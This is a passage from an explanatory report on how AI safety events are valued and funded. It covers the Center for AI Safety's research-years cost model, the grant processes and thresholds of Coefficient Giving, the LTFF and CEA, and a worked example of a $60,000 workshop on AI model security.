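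QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt

Here s is the value of an hour of this type of researcher's work relative to a research scientist's, and a is ability. In year t of the career, h is the amount of research done, r is its relevance, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is a discount for later work, and q is the probability of still working in AI. The event's benefit is the difference between the model's results with and without the event, summed over all participants.

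The Center gives a simple example in which 100 average researchers attend a programme costing $100,000, and each then spends 1% of a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That is 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million spent.

For the real programmes, the calculation adds one adjustment at a time. The table gives QARYs per $1 million after each step.

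| Adjustment | Social | Workshop | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Relevance of their research | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

The type of researcher matters because the model counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. So an hour of a professor's time is worth 100 hours of a student's. This favours the social and the workshop, which attracted more professors. The last row is much lower mainly because the Center values research 20% less for each year of delay, so work done in ten years is worth about 11% as much as work done now. The discount hardly affects the ranking of the three programmes, since they all aim to change research straight away.

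The social does so well because it cost only $5,200, or about $15 per participant. The workshop cost $110,000, or about $200 per participant, mostly for awards. Participants in both had already travelled to NeurIPS at someone else's expense, so the figures are of little use for judging a retreat that has to pay for beds and flights. According to the model, cutting the workshop's awards by $75,000 would reduce its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250 but double the research gained per dollar.

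For comparison, paying a very able scientist $500,000 to spend a year on a relevant topic would produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. On these figures, the social would still match that rate if the model overestimated its effect by a factor of 170. The workshop would match it if the overestimate were a factor of about 19, and the prize if it were only just over two.

Such large errors are possible because nobody had measured how the events affected participants' research. Instead, the Center asked people who had worked on the programmes what they believed, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It admits that most of the assumptions came from "a short moment of thought". It found that switching between two plausible views about the relevance of different topics could change the final result by a factor of more than 1,000.

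One reader calculated that the model's estimate for the social comes to about half a QARY for each of the roughly 310 attendees, and found this surprisingly high for one evening. Another asked where the beliefs about changed research came from, and did not find the explanation very useful to outsiders. The model is most helpful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, if an organiser expects the professors at a social to continue the same research and sets their change in relevance to zero, nearly all the estimated benefit disappears.

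The social would also be hard to scale up. A funder can't turn $1 million into 29,000 QARYs by paying for 190 socials, because there aren't enough professors who haven't already been to one. This is why the Center for AI Safety did not conclude that it should give up workshops and prizes. It recommended replacing the guesses about relevance with evidence, by comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar people who did not attend. Researchers' papers are public, so an organiser could do much of this without a survey.

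## How funders decide which events to back

Funders have to decide whether to back an event before there is evidence of what it achieved, such as survey answers or joint papers. They therefore have to judge the plan, its organizers, and whether someone else would pay for the event if they didn't.

### Applying to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and rarely funds unsolicited proposals, except through open calls. In November 2026, its *Apply for Funding* page listed two calls that cover events. One is for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI. The other, *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*, also covers biosecurity, forecasting and the use of AI to improve how people reason. Past grants of the second kind range from EA Global to Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students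 interested in existential risk. Coefficient Giving prefers organisers of AI events to use the AI call, but thinks the choice is unlikely to affect the outcome.

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks capacity building (GCRCB) team fill in a form about themselves, their organisation if they have one, and the activities they want funded. Staff may then send written questions, arrange a call or consult outside experts, according to *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*. Staff share applications with a few external advisers by default, so applicants who want only the funder's own staff to see something, such as a guest list, have to ask for this on the form.

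Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual stages. An investigator first checks that senior colleagues are interested, then spends one to three months investigating, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Proposals from open calls may go straight to the next stage, conditional approval. At this stage, the investigator writes up the case for the grant, and a manager and senior leaders usually decide within a week or two. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to a body that can legally pay it, such as the Good Ventures Foundation. Conditional approval is in effect the final decision, since more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid.

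Coefficient Giving aims to make most decisions within three months. When Rose and Bergal announced the AI call for its capacity-building team, the target was eight weeks. Payment takes additional time, which depends on who receives the money.

| Recipient | Median days from approval to payment, 2024 | Total if the decision takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 22 | 112 |
| US non-profit | 22 | 112 |
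| Non-profit outside the US | 40 | 130 |
| US university | 50 | 140 |
| University outside the US | 76 | 166 |

An organiser at a British university should apply about six months before she has to pay the venue. Applicants can ask Coefficient Giving for a quicker decision, but it doesn't promise one.

### Four preferences and no weights

Coefficient Giving is especially interested in four kinds of AI event. The first connects experienced professionals with people entering their area, such as a retreat for law students that practising lawyers also attend. The second brings new audiences into the discussion of transformative AI, such as a conference for economists, one of the funder's hypothetical examples. The third gives people who do a particular kind of work a place to meet if they have none. Coefficient Giving's suggested workshop on governing explosive growth driven by AI probably belongs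 here, since few people study the subject. The fourth brings together groups with differing or complementary views of AI and its risks.

Few events could do all of this at once. A first meeting for a dozen specialists in an obscure topic creates a new meeting point but doesn't reach a new audience. An annual workshop is no longer a new meeting point after its first year, however good it is. Coefficient Giving has funded FAR.AI's events for years, so it evidently doesn't require events to be new.

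Research on collaboration gives bridging events the least support. At Harvard, spending an evening in the same room had no detectable effect on collaboration between researchers from different clinical areas. A meeting of AI safety and AI ethics researchers will probably not lead to joint papers. It may still help the two groups learn what the other believes or stop misrepresenting each other in public, but nobody has measured whether meetings achieve that.

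Coefficient Giving doesn't state how much weight each preference carries, what score or cost per person would rule an event out, or what share of applicants it rejects. It was more specific about a 2025 call for charity fundraisers, for which it listed the main factors in its assessment: track record, the strength of the plan, potential for growth, and fit with its existing grants. Basnak (2025) then discussed, in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, why some promising applications were turned down. A similar account for events would help organisers more than another list of examples.

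The best public guide to Open Philanthropy's reasoning is an older piece, *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), adapted from guidance for its staff. Staff ask what need a project fills, who is running it, and whether the same work could cost much less. They write down the best argument that the grant will achieve nothing and explain why it doesn't persuade them. Open Philanthropy also encourages them to make numerical predictions, which they check when a grantee asks for more money.

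One of Levine's questions suits events particularly well. When a project provides a service to other organisations, staff ask those organisations whether they would rather have the money. For a workshop that costs $1,500 per person, a grantmaker could ask a few likely guests whether they would rather attend or receive $1,500 for their own research. The answers would be imperfect, since guests can't know whom they will meet, but it is a bad sign if most of them would take the money.

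Levine also found that applicants often ask for too little because they are guessing what a funder will accept. Staff sometimes ask what an applicant would do with twice as much money. An event organiser might say she would pay for travel from poorer countries, or hire someone to follow up with guests for six months. The follow-up could be the better use of the money, given how quickly the effects of the medical research labs faded.

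### Why a small event can be expensive to assess

Grantmakers' time is scarce as well. Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the capacity-building team has 11 people and gave away over $150 million in 2025. If each person worked 2,000 hours that year, the team gave away about $6,800 per hour of staff time. At that rate, a $60,000 workshop would get about nine hours of one person's time, including reading the application, asking questions and writing up the case. An application from an unknown organiser with an unusual idea could easily need more.

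In 2026 a senior member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff argued that a shortage of grantmakers was delaying grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when a post stays empty, money often sits unused for another year. Staff were also spending more time choosing projects that ought to exist and finding founders for them, and had closed one of their open calls to make time for this.

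All of this favours larger grants to organisers whom the staff already know. Levine says that instead of making five small grants for similar work, Open Philanthropy would look for one organisation that could distribute the money. A two-year grant for FAR.AI's whole events programme takes far less staff time per workshop than separate applications would. It also lets FAR.AI decide which workshops happen, and a newcomer who wants to run a rival workshop has to persuade a funder that the field needs both.

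### How the Long-Term Future Fund explained its choices

The LTFF published more of its reasoning than most funders do. In April 2019 it recommended a grant to Alex Lintz and colleagues at EA Zürich for a two-day workshop for Europeans interested in careers in AI governance. The fund's managers agreed with the organisers that the area was immature and hard to enter, and thought their plan for helping participants get oriented seemed promising. The managers published little other reasoning, and no estimate of how many participants would change career or what they would do without the workshop.

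The same round funded a one-day biosecurity summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the organiser had scheduled right after an industry conference. The managers also introduced her to experienced people who could help it go well, a kind of support that small funders with good contacts can offer besides money. Another grant went to Orpheus Lummis for study. Lummis had used an earlier LTFF grant to run an AI safety unconference after NeurIPS, and the manager who recommended the new grant was pleased with the positive testimonials from that event. The manager was less confident in this grant than in any other recommendation in the round, but vetted it less thoroughly because it was the smallest and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

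The fund had the manager most excited about each grant write the explanation, if that manager had time. Readers therefore learned the best case for a grant but not always the other managers' doubts.

By 2023 one manager investigated each application to the fund and scored it from –5 to +5, and others could add their own scores, according to Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, two of the fund's managers. The fund approved applications whose average score passed a threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications, or 30%.

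The scores were less exact than they look. Managers tried to judge how likely a proposal was to pass the threshold, and didn't score clear cases carefully. One manager guessed that they made explicit numerical estimates for 5 to 20% of grants. Another more often compared a proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one just good enough to fund. If the proposal cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants. This is quicker than estimating the value of either in dollars or research years, and it makes the manager consider what else the money could buy. It works only if the manager has a realistic idea of what breakeven grants achieve.

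The threshold changed with the fund's income. It was 2.0 before November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023. Zhang and Parikh made up examples based on real applications. A $10,000 workshop to train staff in project management would have passed at 2.0 but not at 2.5. A $15,000 grant to bring 10 to 20 materials engineers to a conference on reducing biological risks would have passed at 2.5 but might have failed at 2.9. An organiser turned down in 2023 could have had a better proposal than one funded a year earlier.

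Good attendance figures didn't guarantee a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes a lightly fictionalised $50,000 project in Southeast Asia that included local events and teaching. The project was a borderline case even though its active membership had grown from 20 to more than 250, it had run ten technical workshops, and 85% of participants were satisfied. The fund didn't reveal which of its examples it had accepted, and one reader complained that this made them harder to learn from.

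The LTFF has since closed, and its replacement has no separate rule for events. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund backs individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones. A new workshop fits that description better than one that has already run several times. EA Funds also has an Infrastructure Fund, which can support projects that run effective altruism events.

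### Why CEA stopped funding small events

CEA tried funding other people's events in 2022. Most were small retreats for effective altruism groups, often in places far from the movement's main centres. They included a summit in Cape Town for people building the movement in Africa and a retreat for students of AI governance. In 2023 CEA ended the programme but kept supporting EAGx conferences.

CEA gave several reasons. By its figures, the retreats had produced fewer results per dollar than the conferences. The FTX bankruptcy had left less money for community-building, so every grant had to meet a higher standard. Organisers could still apply to Open Philanthropy, EA Funds or CEA's own team for local groups. CEA also hoped to support more events about a particular cause, such as reducing existential risk.

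CEA also found it hard to judge an event separately from the organisation running it. If a national group with two paid staff asks for $10,000 for a retreat, the retreat may be worth that amount, but the group might do more with the money by paying someone to answer emails from new members. CEA sometimes had to ask a group's main funder whether a retreat was a sensible use of extra money. The staff member who ran the programme leaned towards thinking that a funder understands an organisation better by looking at all its work at once.

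This last reason will probably remain valid the longest. The cost comparison relied on a handful of unusually expensive retreats, and cheaper ones could reverse the result. But even a very cheap retreat may not be the best use of a group's next grant. However, a funder who assesses only whole organisations cannot help three volunteers who want to hold one meeting and then return to their jobs. Some of the events CEA had supported were the first of their kind in their region, and CEA stressed that closing the programme didn't mean they had been a mistake.

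### When somebody else might pay

CEA could leave small events to other funders partly because it believed those funders would pay for some of them. The same belief lowers the counterfactual value of any grant, since a funder achieves little by paying for an event that would have gone ahead anyway. However, the other funder then keeps its money and can spend it on something else. A full calculation includes both effects:

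Benefit of the grant = (1 − p) × V + p × W

Here p is the chance that another funder would have paid the full cost, V is the value of the event, and W is the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves.

Suppose an event is worth 1.5 times as much as the first funder's best alternative, and there is a 40% chance that another funder would pay for it instead. If the first funder ignores the money the other funder would save, W is zero and the benefit is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The alternative is worth 1, so the first funder should decline. But if the other funder would use the money for something worth 0.8, the benefit rises to 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.22, and the first funder should make the grant. CEA's 2023 comparison used the first calculation. This is reasonable for a funder who thinks others would waste the money, but it undervalues events if those others would spend it nearly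 as well.

Ignoring W can also leave a good event unfunded. If two funders each think there is a 50% chance that the other will pay, both value the grant at 0.75 and reject it.

Funders can avoid this by talking to each other. Levine advises staff to ask any funder who seems a natural fit for a project what they think of it, partly because that funder may know a reason not to support it. Funders can also share the cost. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the LTFF cut a grant for a forecasting tournament from $572,000 to $200,000 because another donor covered the rest. Lightcone Commons has made cost-sharing automatic. According to *Closing the LTFF*, donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is distributing $9 million and another $3 million, they would pay $45,000 and $15,000 towards a $60,000 workshop.

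A project can have a funding gap even if no other funder has rejected it. In the discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring, a reader asked why several well-regarded organisations were still short of money. The staff member replied that some want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, while others have only recently found a use for more money or are waiting for staff to assess them. The staff member added that some could put more money to good use, but the benefit would fall short of the funder's standard.

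Levine adds a test for larger organisations, which often show funders their most attractive project. If a group has plenty of money and would run the workshop anyway, the grant pays for something else in its budget. Staff therefore ask why the group can't use the money it already has. If it has enough but won't spend it on the workshop, it may not value the workshop much, and a funder should find out why.

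### What established sciences do differently

Funders in older fields rely more on published criteria and outside judges. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has long assessed proposals, including those for conferences, on their intellectual merit and broader benefits to society. It has also expected conference organisers to show that the regular meetings of professional societies couldn't do the same job. Coefficient Giving is similarly interested in creating meeting points where none exist.

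Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany hosts week-long computer science seminars, and the Banff International Research Station in Canada does the same for mathematics. Both offer successful applicants a place at a residential centre instead of a cash grant. Researchers propose a subject and a list of people to invite, and scientists judge the proposals against each other. Each centre has a limited number of weeks to fill, so reviewers only have to decide which meetings are best. Coefficient Giving and the LTFF also have to decide whether an event is worth more than other uses of the money, such as a doctoral student's salary.

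AI safety could copy parts of this. A funder that booked a venue for ten weeks a year could invite proposals and let a panel of researchers choose among them, which would take much less of its staff's time. But the panel would need enough qualified people who weren't applying themselves, and ILIAD has already found it hard to match papers with suitable reviewers. Committees may also turn down the kind of risky proposal that NSF's staff valued in the Ideas Labs.

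### Speed, openness and conflicts of interest

AI safety funders can be much faster than a yearly competition. The LTFF took a median of 29 days to respond between January 2022 and April 2023, although one applicant reported waiting about four months and getting no reply to two emails. The fund was short of money and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants above its threshold. EA Funds hasn't yet set a target response time for the Transformative AI Fund, and warns that responses will be slower in the fund's first few months. EA Funds plans to publish response times in a quarterly report before the end of 2026.

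Quick funding decisions matter more for some events than others. Someone who wants to hold a dinner during a conference next month needs an answer within days. The organiser of a residential workshop has to book the venue half a year ahead anyway, so she loses little by waiting three months for an answer, as long as she knows when it will come.

The LTFF became less open over time. In 2019 its managers gave unusually frank reasons for their grants, including doubts about people they were funding. By 2021 the fund was showing reports to grantees before publishing them, and grantees could choose not to have one. In the sixteen months to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. Managers believed many wanted to avoid a public association with effective altruism. When the fund's chair stepped down in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on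 the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had little insight into how the fund worked. The Transformative AI Fund intends to publish regular figures and representative explanations, and to include private grants in the totals.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when the people who know a field best are friends, colleagues and former housemates of those asking for money. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that many staff have close ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and that these ties are a source of useful information as well as conflicts. In its early years the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, published many of these relationships. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that it generally stopped doing so in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

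At the LTFF, by contrast, managers noted possible conflicts of interest in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the person concerned should withdraw from the vote. The fund expected to give much of its money to people its managers already knew, so it let few conflicts block a grant and tried to disclose them instead. Disclosure gave donors information they could check, but it was uncomfortable for managers and applicants, who might have to reveal a romantic relationship to get a small grant approved. One suggested compromise is to let a grantmaker withdraw from a decision without saying why.

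Events also create some conflicts of interest, because grantmakers often attend the meetings they pay for and get to know the organisers there. Adam Gleave, now chief executive of FAR.AI, was an LTFF manager in 2021, and Oliver Habryka, another manager, started Lightcone Commons. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, the venue that ILIAD and The Curve use, so it could gain financially if donors fund more events there. None of this suggests that anyone has made a bad grant, but a private funder could bar the people who advise it on events from receiving the grants, as EPSRC does with sandpit mentors.

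Outsiders can apply to all of these funders without an introduction, an advantage over invitation-only philanthropy, but they may still find it harder to succeed. Levine writes that many of Open Philanthropy's favourite grants support an excellent person with few conditions, and staff can recognise such people more easily if they have met them or know their referees. One unsuccessful LTFF applicant reported knowing few people in the research community and therefore having no references. The ideal organiser of an event meant to reach people outside the field may be someone no AI safety grantmaker has heard of, such as a respected engineer.

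### A $60,000 workshop

In a hypothetical example, two organisers want to hold a three-day workshop on protecting advanced AI models from theft, for 20 experienced security specialists from banks, cloud companies and government and 20 people who want to move into the work. They ask for $60,000, or $1,500 per participant: $22,000 for the venue and food, $18,000 for rooms, $12,000 for the newcomers' travel, and $8,000 for their own time.

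The workshop appears to suit Coefficient Giving well because it connects professionals with newcomers and brings security staff from banks into discussions of AI risk. Coefficient Giving has also named the security of advanced AI models as an area where training programmes may be neglected. But the workshop's value depends on who comes. If only five of the specialists accept, the newcomers will mostly meet each other. Ten written acceptances from senior people would strengthen the application much more than another page about the importance of security.

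A grantmaker would next ask whether these people already have somewhere to meet. If most of the specialists attend an AI track at a large security conference, the need for a separate workshop is less clear. The organisers could instead hold a one-day workshop in the same city the day after the conference. Guests would already have paid for flights, and the organisers would need few hotel rooms. That might bring the cost down to $30,000, though the group would lose the evenings together.

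The LTFF's method gives a rough idea of what the full workshop has to achieve. Suppose a breakeven grant is a $20,000 stipend for someone trying to move into AI safety, and one in four such stipends adds a person to the field who wouldn't have joined otherwise. The workshop costs as much as three stipends, which would add 0.75 people on average. To match that through recruitment alone, it has to raise each of its 20 newcomers' chances of entering the field by 3.75 percentage points (0.75 / 20). If the workshop cost $30,000, the figure would be about 1.9 points. If half of the newcomers have already accepted jobs in AI security, the workshop has to raise the other ten's chances by 7.5 points at the original cost.

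Those targets look modest, which is why grantmakers can find events so attractive. But the changes are far too small to detect with 20 people, so a funder who approves the workshop on these grounds won't be able to tell whether it met the targets. She could still ask for evidence that the changes are likely, such as a list of vacancies the specialists are trying to fill.

The organisers' finances could change the decision too. If they work for a non-profit that has just received a $2 million general grant, a grantmaker will ask why its budget doesn't already cover the workshop. If they are two volunteers with no other income, the workshop probably won't happen without help, but the grantmaker will want to know whether they have run anything before. The specialists' employers may pay their own staff's costs, and if that covered rooms and meals for 20 people, the organisers might need only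 about $40,000.

The subject also creates a security risk, because specialists who speak freely about weaknesses in AI companies' defences could help someone steal a model. The LTFF refused to fund projects that it expected to do more harm than good, however much money it had. A grantmaker might therefore insist that the organisers check guests' identities and agree in advance which topics are off limits, and turn the workshop down if they haven't considered the risk.
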